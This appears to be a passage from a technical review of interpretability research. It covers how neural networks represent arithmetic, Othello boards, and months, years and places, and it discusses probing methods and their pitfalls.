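In these experiments, a plot of the embeddings could still be blurred halfway through training when test accuracy was already perfect, so anyone using the plot to check whether the network had learned the task would usually have found out late. Some earlier researchers had treated a reorganisation of the embeddings as the main signal of generalisation. Hwang and Park qualify the order of the stages, because the shape can start to form as the symmetry stage ends, but in most cases it becomes visible only after the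 number of dimensions has dropped.

How early one can detect the circular method depends on what one measures. Nanda and colleagues could detect it thousands of passes before test accuracy rose because they knew which five frequencies to measure, but they knew this only from studying the finished network. For someone watching a new network, accuracy on held-out examples is quicker and more direct than a plot. Some networks never form a circle, as the lines and curves found by Zhong and colleagues show.

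### Arithmetic without circles in the embeddings

The structure can also be outside the embedding table. In *Learning to grok*, He, Doshi and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on a harder problem. Each sequence followed a hidden rule $z = ax + by$ (mod 29), with $a$ and $b$ varying between sequences. The network had to infer the rule from the examples in its prompt, even for rules that did not appear in training.

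In two-layer networks, the number embeddings formed two circles. The numbers were ordered by repeated multiplication, as in the example with 7, and successive numbers in this order alternated between the circles. When He and colleagues looked for the same structure in a four-layer network, they could not find it, even though this network was better at combining the examples. Judging the networks only by how structured their embeddings were would therefore have wrongly ranked the two-layer networks higher.

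The circles appeared in the activations instead. He and colleagues plotted the output of one part of a later attention layer in the four-layer network for every pair $(x, y)$ and found a "circle of circles", with small circles arranged around a large one. The two-layer network had a similar pattern in its first layer. They suspect that any transformer needs such a component to solve this task.

In *In-Context Algebra*, Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on a task where a token stands for a different element in each sequence, so no fixed embedding can give it a useful place on a number circle. The transformers still reached nearly perfect accuracy, even on algebraic systems absent from training. They worked with the symbols instead of positions on a circle. If the prompt already contained the answer to $x$ combined with $y$, one attention component copied it as the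 answer to $y$ combined with $x$. The networks also recognised the element that leaves others unchanged, as 0 does in addition, and ruled out answers by keeping track of which elements belonged to the system.

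## The board inside an Othello-playing model

Othello-GPT is a transformer that predicts moves in the board game Othello. Its most interesting structure is also in its activations. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained it only on lists of moves, then used probes to test whether its activations contained the state of the board.

### A network that receives only moves

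In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board, which starts with four discs in the centre. A move is legal only if it encloses one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's discs. The enclosed discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times in a game, so finding out what is on a square generally requires replaying the moves.

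Othello-GPT has eight layers and 512-dimensional activations. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square except the four in the centre. The model learned from 20 million games of random legal moves. Nothing in its input describes the board, the colours or the rules. B4 and C4 are neighbouring squares, but their embeddings start out as unrelated random numbers.

On new games, the network's top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained copy. Memorisation can't explain this, because when Li and colleagues chose one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the training data, the error rate was still only 0.02%. A version trained on about 112,000 championship games did worse, at 5.17%.

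### Why a plot does not display the board

The 60 input embeddings cannot show the current board, because the row for C4 is the same in every game, whatever is on C4. Only the activations can contain it. Each layer produces one activation vector per move, and that vector has to carry information about all 64 squares. In a PCA plot of these vectors, each point represents an entire board position. Two axes cannot separate the states of 64 squares, each with three possibilities, and the directions of greatest variance may reflect something else, such as how far the game has progressed.

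A probe deals with one square at a time. For square $s$, a linear probe multiplies the activation $\mathbf{x}$ by a matrix with three rows,

$$\text{scores} = \mathbf{W}_s\,\mathbf{x},$$

and converts the three scores into probabilities for black, white and empty. A simple program replays the games to supply the correct labels, and training adjusts $\mathbf{W}_s$ while Othello-GPT's own weights stay fixed. Li and colleagues also tried a nonlinear probe, which has a hidden layer of its own. The ranges below cover all eight layers.

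| Probe for black, white or empty | Errors, trained network | Errors, untrained network |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 20.4% to 23.1% | 26.7% to 28.9% |
| Nonlinear | 1.7% to 11.3% | 25.4% to 26.4% |

Always guessing "empty" is wrong 47% of the time. The probes on the untrained network did much better because some information about the moves survives even random weights, so the useful comparison is between the two columns. Training Othello-GPT helped the linear probe only a little but helped the nonlinear one greatly. The untrained network is also a check on whether the nonlinear probe was replaying the game by itself, since a probe that could do that from any scrambled record of the moves should have done well there too. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represented the board, but in a nonlinear form.

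### Changing a disc

To test whether the network used this information, Li and colleagues changed one disc at a time. They adjusted an activation by gradient descent until the probe's output for a square such as E6 switched from white to black, then let the remaining layers run. Editing one layer was not enough, because later layers also use the unedited activations of earlier moves. In one example, the next layer restored the original colour. The researchers therefore repeated the edit at every layer from a chosen starting layer onwards.

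They then compared the network's top moves with the legal moves on the edited board, counting illegal moves it included and legal moves it missed as errors. Over 1,000 cases, the edits reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. In another 1,000 cases, where no legal game can reach the edited board, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The network could not have memorised continuations for those boards, so this is strong evidence that its later layers compute legal moves from the information the probe reads.

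The researchers also mapped which squares affected a given prediction by editing each square in turn. In the network trained on random games, these were almost exactly the squares that made the move legal. In the network trained on championship games, many other squares mattered too, as one would expect if it had learned from players who were trying to win.

### Mine and yours

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that the same network represented the board linearly, about a year after earlier work had concluded that the representation was nonlinear. Instead of labelling discs black or white, they labelled a disc "mine" if it belonged to the player whose turn it was and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. With these labels, a linear probe classified up to 99.6% of squares correctly, compared with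 at most 75.0% using black and white.

A little algebra shows why the labels matter so much. Let $m$ be +1 for a disc that is "mine" and −1 for one that is "yours", and let $t$ be +1 on black's turns and −1 on white's. The colour of the disc, with +1 for black, is then

$$\text{colour} = m \times t.$$

Suppose the activation has a direction along which $m$ varies. A high value means a black disc on black's turns and a white disc on white's turns. A linear probe gives that direction a single fixed weight, so it will be wrong on half of the turns whether the weight is positive or negative. Reading $t$ from another direction doesn't help, because a linear probe can only add the two and the colour depends on their product. A hidden layer can compute the product, so the nonlinear probe was doing part of the computation itself.

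The 75% accuracy fits this explanation. Averaged over a game, about 53% of squares are empty. A probe that identified every empty square and guessed the colour of the rest at random would be right about 76% of the time.

Changing a disc also became simpler. Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of the probe's "mine" or "yours" direction to the activation at each layer, which reduced the errors from 2.72 to 0.10, about as well as gradient descent had done. To erase a disc, they added the "empty" direction, and the errors fell from 2.73 to 0.02. When a player moves to a square, the first attention layer passes on this information in a direction almost opposite to that square's "empty" direction (an average cosine of −0.86), so "empty" roughly means "nobody has played here".

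The new labels suit the game because the rules are the same for both players, so a network that represents discs as "mine" and "yours" needs only one version of them. But a person looking at the board sees black and white, and Nanda and colleagues describe the mistake of using those labels as "projecting our preconceptions". Li and colleagues had correctly measured how poorly a linear probe separated black from white, but their measurement couldn't show whether some other description of the board was linear, because a probe tests only the distinction its labels define.

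An analyst can choose the wrong unit as well as the wrong label. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) examined a transformer trained on the steps of solving a puzzle. Its activations represented the state of the larger substructures that the puzzle's constraints apply to, rather than the state of each cell. Training one probe per cell, as in the Othello method, would have targeted the wrong unit.

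### What a probe's score is worth

Probes are popular because they give a number that others can check on held-out data and can find information spread over hundreds of coordinates. Researchers have also used them to read latitude and longitude from language models. The main worry is that a flexible probe can learn the task itself.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. Suppose a probe has to name the part of speech of each word in a sentence. As *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) explains, the probe could simply memorise that the vector for "walk" goes with "verb", without using any grammatical information. A control task exposes such memorising. The researcher gives each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, so that "walk" might count as an adjective wherever it appears,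 and trains a second probe of the same design on these labels. The difference between the two scores is called selectivity:

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

If selectivity is low, the real score is weak evidence about the network, because the probe could have done nearly as well by memorising. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than probes with a hidden layer when both identified parts of speech with similar accuracy, which is a reason to try a linear probe first.

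The method assumes that the network's vectors contain nothing that corresponds to the random labels, which *Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes. Its own probing method scored about 94% on real parts of speech and 74% on random ones. Those scores would have made it the least selective method in the comparison, although a different test had pointed to the opposite conclusion. A vector that identifies the word "walk" makes any label for that word easy to learn, so a high score on random labels may come from the vectors rather than the probe.

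A control probe also has to be able to use any shortcut that the real probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which activations from a chain of reasoning would work in an intervention. Activations from early in the chain worked more often, so a probe could have scored well just by detecting position. The researchers shuffled the labels among activations at the same position and trained control probes on the shuffled labels. All 50 real probes beat their controls.

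In Othello the corresponding shortcut is the move number, since the board fills up as the game goes on. Choosing the most common state of each square at each move gives 61.8% accuracy, far below 99.6%. (Nanda and colleagues' other baseline, a probe on an untrained network, is less helpful. It scored about 35%, which is worse than always guessing "empty", so Li and colleagues' untrained network is the better comparison.)

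Even a highly selective probe can read information that the network doesn't use. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, point out that many descriptions of a situation may be readable from the same activations, and a probe doesn't show which of them the network relies on. Othello-GPT partly illustrates this. From about move 30 onwards, Nanda and colleagues increasingly found the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board, so the network must sometimes have another way to find them. Changing discs still worked at that stage, cutting errors from 1.99 to 0.11, which suggests two or more methods run side by side.

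A low probe score is harder to interpret than a high one. The information may be absent, or it may be present in a form the probe can't read or under a different label. The linear probe for black and white scored low even though the board could be read almost perfectly in another way.

### Probes compared with unsupervised inspection

Plots, nearest-neighbour lists and sparse autoencoders start without labels. Othello allows a fair comparison between these methods and probes because researchers can always check the results against the true board.

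| | Probe | Unsupervised inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Labels needed | The true answer for every training example | None to begin with, but people need some to interpret and check the result |
| Chance of a false find | Moderate: the probe may memorise or take a shortcut, but controls can measure this | Higher: methods can create shapes, and people can pick the most attractive of many plots |
| Chance of a surprise | Low: the researcher has already chosen what to look for | Higher: patterns can appear that nobody had thought to label |

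A program can produce millions of labels for Othello, but people have to write the labels for most properties of language. Inspection doesn't require labels. Hinton inspected a network trained on family trees and found units for generation and branch of the family, although neither was given explicitly in the data.

Unsupervised methods can also miss structure that a probe finds easily. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders with Board Game Models* describes an earlier search for sparse autoencoder features that each represent one state of one square, which found features for only 33 of the 192 possible states. That count assumes one feature per state, but an autoencoder could also spread a state over several features or combine neighbouring squares in one. *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer* (2025) argues that autoencoders are preferable because they show how features combine, while linear probes mainly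 find whatever helps with classification.

Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, used both linear probes and an unsupervised detector to find illegal moves. The probes accurately separated legal from illegal moves, and also distinguished moves to an occupied square, moves that enclosed nothing and moves out of turn. The detector used only the distances between the activations of successive moves, comparing those before the move in question with those after it. Given one illegal and one legal move, it scored the illegal one higher about 68% of the time, or 75% with the best sparse autoencoder, where chance is 50%. It needed 2,000 legal games to establish what distances were normal, but no examples of illegal moves.

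The two approaches can also be combined. A linear probe has a weight vector for each square, and Li and colleagues used PCA to plot these vectors, joining neighbouring squares with lines. The result was a rough, distorted grid, even though the probes had received no information about which squares were neighbours. However, the untrained network also produced a jumbled version of the grid, so the picture alone couldn't show how much of the structure came from Othello-GPT's training.

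Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, turned this picture into a measurement. Their probe has one vector $\mathbf{r}_s$ for each square and one vector $\mathbf{f}_c$ for each state (mine, yours or empty). It converts the activation into a matrix $\mathbf{B}$ and scores every combination as

$$\mathbf{r}_s^\top\, \mathbf{B}\, \mathbf{f}_c.$$

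With 52 numbers per square and 2 per state, this probe reached 99% accuracy with 57.5% as many parameters as 192 separate directions would need. About 60% of a square's nearest neighbours among the vectors were also its neighbours on the board. The number of rows and columns between two squares explained 54% of the variance in how similar their vectors were.

Lee and colleagues ran two controls. In the first, they replaced Othello-GPT's activations with sums of random vectors that encoded the same boards, and the 54% fell to 24%. In the second, they used randomly coloured boards, most of which could not occur in a game, and the figure was 3%. Some of the grid therefore comes from the way discs cluster in Othello, but more than half of the effect requires Othello-GPT's own activations. All three probes were 99% accurate on their own data, so accuracy could not reveal the difference. This approach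 requires the analyst to guess the structure in advance, and Lee and colleagues don't claim that the network stores separate vectors for squares and states.

### One board or many local rules?

Several networks have a readable board. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), Yuan and Søgaard found that seven language models, from GPT-2 to Qwen2.5, learned very similar features of the board when trained on the game. *MetaOthello* (2026) trained networks on variants with different rules, and linear probes could read squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty" in each. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning* (2024) describes a chess model that was trained on 16 million human games and predicts a legal move 99.8% of the time. A linear probe can read its board too.

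None of this shows how a network works out the board. Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024), in *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, found many rules in Othello-GPT that each cover a small part of the board. One is roughly "if someone has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, shift B4, C4 and D4 towards 'yours'". This rule also applies wrongly when B4 or C4 is "mine", and later layers have to correct the error. They also found 610 neurons that each detect particular arrangements of discs that make one move legal. Their best guess was that the network's whole method is a collection of such rules, though they couldn't exclude a single concise algorithm alongside them.

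Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, automated the search. They fitted a short decision tree to each neuron, using the true board as input. The trees explained more than 70% of the variance for 913 of the 2,048 neurons in the sixth of the eight layers. The researchers then switched off the neurons for one arrangement, such as a particular diagonal that makes H3 legal. For squares outside the central 4 × 4, this nearly eliminated the move's probability in 7.7% of positions with that arrangement, compared with 0.8% of positions where a different arrangement made the same move legal. The network clearly uses these rules, but the move usually kept much of its probability, so the network must have other ways to predict it.

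Local rules and a coherent board may not be mutually exclusive. Commenters on Lin and colleagues' post pointed out that replaying a game takes up to 60 sequential steps, while Othello-GPT has only eight layers. The model therefore has to do many steps in parallel, and even a tidy algorithm run that way would look like a mass of unrelated local checks.

Vafa and colleagues tested whether networks represent a coherent board without looking inside them. They gave every board a random label, 0 or 1, trained networks briefly on a few labelled games, and checked the predictions for other games. A network that organises games by their boards should give the same answer to two games that reach the same position. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a transformer pretrained on Othello scored 0.70, and one that started from random weights scored 0.71. The pretrained transformer was also worse at giving different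 answers to different boards (0.62 against 0.84). When the researchers trained networks to output the board itself, the predicted boards often contained mistakes but still had the right set of legal moves. They conclude that such networks often recover only "enough of" the board to find those moves.

This is consistent with the linear probes' 99.6% accuracy. Those probes were trained on a very large number of labelled positions, so they could detect the board even if it was a minor part of the activation. Vafa and colleagues measured what a network relies on when it has few examples, which seems to be the list of legal moves.

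The training data also matter. Cao and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Vafa's group, in which a network trained on championship games sometimes accepted a move after one sequence but rejected it after another that led to the same board. Replacing even a small share of its moves with other legal ones made most of its games invalid. The network trained on random games did not have this problem, probably because random play reaches the same kinds of board through many more sequences of moves.

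In chess, there is evidence of more than local rules. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess engine. Its network represents the best moves later in the game, and in some positions its choice of the current move depends on those representations. But unlike Othello-GPT, Leela receives the board as input, so it can use all its layers to choose a move.

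## Months, years and places in language models

Researchers have found places, months and years arranged like maps, calendars and timelines in language models' activations. How often words occur together can explain much of these arrangements. That doesn't settle whether the models use them, and experiments on weekdays and months have had mixed results.

### Coordinates and dates in Llama 2

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, compiled six lists of names with known locations or dates. They ran every name through Llama 2, a family of language models from Meta, and saved each layer's activation at the name's last token. They trained linear probes on these activations to predict latitude and longitude, or the date. They tested the probes on names left out of training and measured accuracy with R², the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions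 explain. The table gives R² about three-fifths of the way through the layers.

| List | Names | R², 7 billion parameters | R², 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places in the world | 39,585 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Places in the United States | 29,997 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Places in New York City | 19,838 | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| Historical figures (year of death) | 37,539 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Songs, films and books (release date) | 31,321 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
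| *New York Times* headlines | 28,389 | 0.56 | 0.75 |

Probes with a hidden layer improved on these figures by at most 0.02. Including a question about the location in the prompt made little difference, but putting ten random tokens before the name lowered accuracy.

A high R² could still mislead. Suppose the model represents only which country a place is in, with a separate direction for each country. A probe could weight each direction by that country's latitude and so put every city at the centre of its country. The map would then come from the probe's labels. Gurnee and Tegmark tested for this by leaving out one country at a time. For each city in that country, they measured the share of other places that the probe predicted to be closer to the city's true location than its prediction for the city itself. For the largest model, this share was 7% normally and 16% when the country was left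 out, compared with 50% by chance. The probe tended to put the missing country in the right direction from the rest of the world, but at the wrong position. They call this weak evidence that the model has coordinates of its own, which the probe learns to convert into degrees. Features for regions that cross borders could give the same result.

To test whether the model uses the information, they looked for neurons whose weights point in nearly the same direction as a probe's. One neuron in the smallest model had a correlation of 0.77 with release dates. Fixing its activation at different values changed the decade that the model predicted for a famous song, a film and a book. When they silenced a neuron related to location, the model became much worse at predicting "Europe" at the end of a sentence about Mount Etna. But they chose the sentences with the largest effects, so these examples show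 only that such neurons affect some predictions.

### Weekdays and months on circles

A probe for latitude needs thousands of known latitudes, but Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found circles in language models without specifying in advance what to look for. They started from sparse autoencoders, which are trained with a penalty on the number of features active at once. Two features could span a circle's plane, but both would be active almost all the time. The penalty therefore favours many features that each cover part of the circle and whose vectors have high cosine similarities.

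Engels and colleagues grouped features by cosine similarity, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and plotted the principal components. In GPT-2, the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century each lay in order around a circle. Mistral 7B also had circles for days and months. The circle was usually in the second and third components. The first component reflected the overall strength of the signal, so the full shape was more like a cone.

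To rely less on visual inspection, they scored 1,000 groups from GPT-2 on whether the plane needs two dimensions. The plane doesn't need both if it splits into two independent quantities, such as latitude and longitude, or into alternatives that never occur together, such as breeds of dog. Days, months and years ranked 9th, 28th and 15th, respectively. They could have used the score to shortlist all three, but a person still had to recognise them.

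They then gave the models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Llama 3 8B answered 143 of 144 month questions and 29 of 49 weekday questions correctly. Mistral 7B got 125 and 31 right. GPT-2 has both circles but could not do the arithmetic. It got only 10 and 8 right, close to what guessing would give.

For the two models that could do the task, Engels and colleagues intervened on the activation at the starting day. They used a probe to find the circle within the top five principal components, moved the point to another day's position, and set everything else in the activation to its average. This is a strong test because it left only the circle for later layers to use. In early layers, the intervention changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the other day. Editing the plane from the autoencoder also worked. At layer 8 of Mistral,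 it put the new answer ahead of the old one by 2.01 points in the model's raw scores, compared with 2.58 for the probe's plane. At layer 6, the autoencoder's plane from layer 8 still gave a lead of 2.32, while the probe's plane from layer 8 had no effect.

### Reading the month and adding the numbers

These interventions show that the models read the starting day or month from the circle, but not that they then add by rotating around it, as the small networks trained on modular addition do. *Arithmetic in the Wild* tested this in Llama 3.1 8B and found that the model does ordinary addition. For "six months after August", it computes 6 + 8 = 14 at layer 18 and converts 14 to February in later layers.

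The best evidence comes from moving activations between prompts. The researchers took the part of the activation that holds the result of "6+8=" and put it into an unrelated question about months. The model then answered "February", about as reliably as it normally answers month questions. Inserting the result of "six months after August" into an addition prompt made the model output 14, or sometimes 114, in over 60% of cases. It never output a month. Sums of 3 and 15 stayed distinct at this stage, although both lead to March. When the model got a question wrong, such as "twenty months after October", it had often computed the correct sum and failed only at converting it to a month. The circle for the answer appeared at the end of the prompt only at layers 22 to 25, after the addition.

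The two sets of results are compatible. Engels and colleagues edited the circle at the word that names the starting month. A model that adds 6 and 8 still has to identify the month as August, so moving the point on the circle would change the answer under either method. The later layers seem to get the starting month from the circle. Mistral 7B might still use its circle differently, since the addition study covered only Llama 3.1 8B.

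### Why the months form a circle

GPT-2 has month circles that it can't use for arithmetic, so they probably don't arise from a need to do arithmetic. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada and colleagues derive the circle from word counts. They start from the result that word embeddings consist of the leading eigenvectors of a matrix $M^\star$, whose entry for two words is close to their pointwise mutual information. They then assume that the entry for two months depends only on the interval between them, so January and March have the same entry as June and August, or December and February.

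Four seasons are enough to show what follows. Let a season's entry be 1 with itself, 0.5 with its neighbours and 0.2 with the opposite season. In the order spring, summer, autumn, winter, the matrix is

$$
\mathbf{M} = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 0.5 & 0.2 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 1 & 0.5 & 0.2 \\ 0.2 & 0.5 & 1 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 0.2 & 0.5 & 1 \end{bmatrix}.
$$

Each row is the row above moved one place to the right, with the last number going to the front, which makes the matrix circulant. Multiplying the matrix by the list (1, 0, −1, 0) gives (0.8, 0, −0.8, 0), the same list times 0.8. The list (0, 1, 0, −1) is also multiplied by 0.8. These two lists are a cosine and a sine sampled at four points, and both are eigenvectors with eigenvalue 0.8.

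To get the coordinates, we scale each eigenvector to length 1 and multiply it by the square root of its eigenvalue. Spring is then at (0.63, 0), summer at (0, 0.63), autumn at (−0.63, 0) and winter at (0, −0.63). The seasons lie in order around a circle, although the matrix does not explicitly contain one. The two coordinates have the same scale because the cosine and sine eigenvectors have the same eigenvalue.

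The other two eigenvectors are (1, 1, 1, 1), with eigenvalue 2.2, and (1, −1, 1, −1), with eigenvalue 0.2. The first moves all the seasons by the same amount, and PCA removes it by subtracting the average. The second raises spring and autumn by 0.22 and lowers summer and winter by 0.22, which bends the ring slightly.

The same argument works for any number $n$ of evenly spaced items. Let $C(m)$ be the entry for two items $m$ steps apart, and let $\theta = 2\pi k/n$, where $k$ is the number of waves that fit around the ring. Multiplying row $i$ of the matrix by the list $\cos\theta j$ gives

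$$
\sum_m C(m)\cos(\theta i+\theta m) = \cos\theta i \sum_m C(m)\cos\theta m \;-\; \sin\theta i\sum_m C(m)\sin\theta m.
$$

The last sum is zero, because $C(m)=C(-m)$ while the sine changes sign, so steps forward and back cancel. What remains is the original cosine times a fixed number,

$$
\lambda_k = \sum_m C(m)\cos\theta m,
$$

and the sine has the same eigenvalue. Waves of this kind are called Fourier modes, and they are eigenvectors of every symmetric circulant matrix.

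The symmetry alone doesn't guarantee that a plot will show the months in calendar order. The slowest wave, which goes round once a year, must also have the largest eigenvalue after the constant one. If the seasons had an entry of 0.2 with their neighbours and 0.5 with the opposite season, the cosine and sine would each have an eigenvalue of 0.5 and the alternating list would have 1.1. The plot would then mainly separate spring and autumn from summer and winter. In real text, the entries fall off roughly exponentially as the interval grows, so slower waves have larger eigenvalues.

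### Years, states and ripples

The years from 1700 to 2020 form a line with two ends. The eigenvectors are still waves, but the ends shift their frequencies away from whole numbers. For an exponential fall-off, the wave with frequency $k$ has the amplitude

$$
a = \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma}{1+\sigma^2k^2}},
$$

where a larger $\sigma$ means that the entries fall off more slowly. The slowest wave rises through most of the period, and the next one has a single peak or trough in the middle. Plotting one against the other gives an open loop. Faster waves have smaller amplitudes and bend the curve in further directions, which gives it ripples in a three-dimensional plot.

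Karkada and colleagues compared these predictions with word embeddings computed from 2.72 billion words of Wikipedia and with activations in Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. In both, the months formed a circle and the years formed a rippled curve, and the predicted curves agreed well with them. They took the strength and $\sigma$ of the fall-off from measured counts. The theory predicted the relative amplitudes of the waves better than their absolute size.

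The exceptions also support the explanation. The Wikipedia curve has kinks at the two world wars, because so many articles discuss those years that the dates don't co-occur with neighbouring years in the usual way. "May" was out of place among the word embeddings, since it is also a verb, and the researchers left it out when they computed the axes. In Gemma, "May" was not out of place when the prompt made it clear that the word meant the month.

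For the 48 contiguous US states, the main components varied gradually across the map in both kinds of vector, as the theory predicts for places that co-occur less often the farther apart they are. In Gemma, the researchers first had to discard a component that mostly separated two-token names, such as New York, from the others.

The waves also help explain why Gurnee and Tegmark's linear probes worked. Waves of increasing frequency can add up to a straight line, so a probe that gives each wave the right weight can recover a year or a latitude. Karkada and colleagues prove a bound on the squared error that shrinks as the probe receives more components. Halving the bound takes roughly twice as many components for a timeline and four times as many for a map.

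Dyer and Kording's warning that PCA turns smooth signals into waves relies on much the same algebra. The bends in the row of years therefore show little more than that nearby years have similar vectors.

### A circle without the months' own counts

Karkada and colleagues tested whether the circle comes only from how often months occur together. They edited the table of co-occurrence counts, setting every entry for a pair of months to the value expected by chance. They describe this as removing all sentences in which two months co-occur, but that would also have slightly changed the months' counts with other words. After the edit, embeddings with 1,000 dimensions still had the months in the right order around a circle, and their dot products closely matched the original entries for those pairs.

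The circle survived because many other words are seasonal. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" the other way round. Suppose that each word $i$ has a time of year $t_i$ at which it is most common, and that the season affects each word independently. Averaging over the year then gives

$$
\frac{P_{ij}}{P_iP_j} = 1 + K(t_i-t_j),
$$

where $K$ depends only on the time between the two peaks. All the seasonal words together form one large ring, and the months are twelve points on it. The eigenvalues of that ring grow with the number of seasonal words, while the deletion affects only 144 entries, so it hardly changes the leading eigenvectors. Word analogies survived a similar deletion for the same reason.

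In a smaller test, the researchers kept only the twelve months and ten highly seasonal words, again without the counts between months, and still recovered the circle. They could not recover it when they replaced the seasonal words with the numbers "one" to "seventeen".

These results weaken the contrast Gurnee and Tegmark drew between learning "an enormous collection of superficial statistics" and learning representations that reflect the real world. They took their maps as evidence that language models do the second. But pairwise counts also reflect the real world, because people write about neighbouring places together and about skiing in winter, so a model that learned only those counts would have a map too. That map might be crude, since the experiment with states involved 48 places, and nobody has shown that pairwise counts could match Llama 2's accuracy on almost 40,000.

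A map that comes from word counts can still be useful. Mistral and Llama also learned from text, and changing a point on the circles that represent the calendar inside these models changes their answers.

### Steering along the curve

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) tested whether the curve itself matters or only the points on it. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages. At layer 28 of 32, they averaged the activations for all questions with the same answer and drew a smooth curve through the averages. They drew a second curve through the model's average output probabilities. For weekdays, the second curve was also a loop, because the model gives most of the remaining probability to the days next to the right answer.

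They then moved the activation from one answer to another in small steps, either along the curve or in a straight line. Along the curve, the model's answer went from Monday through Tuesday and Wednesday to Thursday. Along the straight line, the probability jumped between days that aren't adjacent, and sometimes went to unrelated words. In the table, departure is the distance between the model's outputs and the curve of natural outputs, added up over the whole path.

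| | Weekdays | Months | Letters | Ages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with distances between outputs: along the curve | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Correlation with distances between outputs: straight line | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.36 |
| Departure from natural outputs: along the curve | 0.34 | 0.36 | 2.42 | 5.21 |
| Departure from natural outputs: straight line | 0.93 | 1.09 | 6.95 | 13.49 |

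Wurgaft and colleagues also worked backwards, choosing a path along the curve of natural outputs and searching for activations that would produce it. For weekdays, the path they found followed the activation curve with an R² of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for a straight line. For ages, the values were 0.47 and 0.24.

Layer 28 is close to the output, though, and each average was for an answer the model was about to give. Activations there mainly set the probabilities of the next word, so it isn't surprising that their arrangement resembles that of the outputs. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, moved the activation around the weekday curve at layer 2 of the same model. The output hardly changed near each day and switched quickly between days. They conclude that the model treats the weekdays as seven separate states that happen to lie in a circle.

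This conflicts with a finding by Engels and colleagues. In Mistral, "very early on Tuesday" moved the Tuesday point slightly towards Monday, and "very late" moved it towards Wednesday, as if the circle represented continuous time. Gupta and colleagues reproduced the shifts in Llama but found them small, at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. When they moved the Wednesday point halfway to the next day in prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", the predicted hour changed by less than 0.02 hours. The model does represent the time of day, but in a direction outside the circle's plane. A step of the same length in that direction, which they took from the difference between late and early times, changed the predicted hour by one to two hours.

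The researchers found nothing else between the days. When a prompt could have meant either Monday or Tuesday, the point usually moved inwards from one of the days instead of along the arc. In almost 50,000 excerpts from web pages, the points for each day were widely scattered, but most of the scatter came from context that moved all seven days together. After the researchers subtracted that shared movement, seven clusters remained.

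The scores of the weekday names account for some of the step pattern, but a smaller pattern remained when the researchers excluded those names. Weekdays are also a hard case for testing continuity, because no day falls between Monday and Tuesday. Gupta and colleagues suggest testing colours next. Their result is still a useful warning, since a curve drawn through seven averages is smooth by construction.

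Counting characters involves many more steps. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in text of fixed width. The model receives tokens, not characters, so it has to work out how much of the line each token fills. They found that it adds up the tokens' lengths and represents the running total as a position on a curve. Attention components then "twist" such curves to estimate the distance to the end of the line. The researchers confirmed this account with interventions. The curve is part of the calculation, whereas Llama's month circle seems only to identify the month.

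### The same cities in different shapes

These shapes depend on a network's training task as well as on text statistics. Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, trained small transformers on questions about 5,075 real cities. Each city appeared only as a code such as c_1234, and the networks never received coordinates. The questions covered seven geometric tasks, including the distance between two cities, the angle formed by three, compass directions and whether a city is inside a given shape. Park sampled the cities for each question, so unlike in ordinary text, information about where cities were came only from the answers, not from how often two cities appeared together.

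Networks that were each trained on a single task arranged the same cities very differently. The cities formed thread-like shapes for the distance task, a two-dimensional sheet for angles, separate fragments for compass directions, and a diffuse cloud for the inside task. A linear probe could still recover the coordinates in most cases. An analyst using only the probe would have concluded that the networks had much the same map, while one using only PCA plots might have missed the map in some of them.

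Training on several tasks made the networks more alike. Park measured their similarity with a score that, like RSA, compares the internal arrangement of the vectors and equals 1 for a perfect match. Even for networks with no task in common, the average score in the later layers rose to about 0.85 when each had learned two or three tasks. With all seven tasks, the first two principal components showed a recognisable map of the world without a probe. The networks couldn't learn to decide whether two line segments cross when trained on that task alone, but they could when trained on any other task as well.

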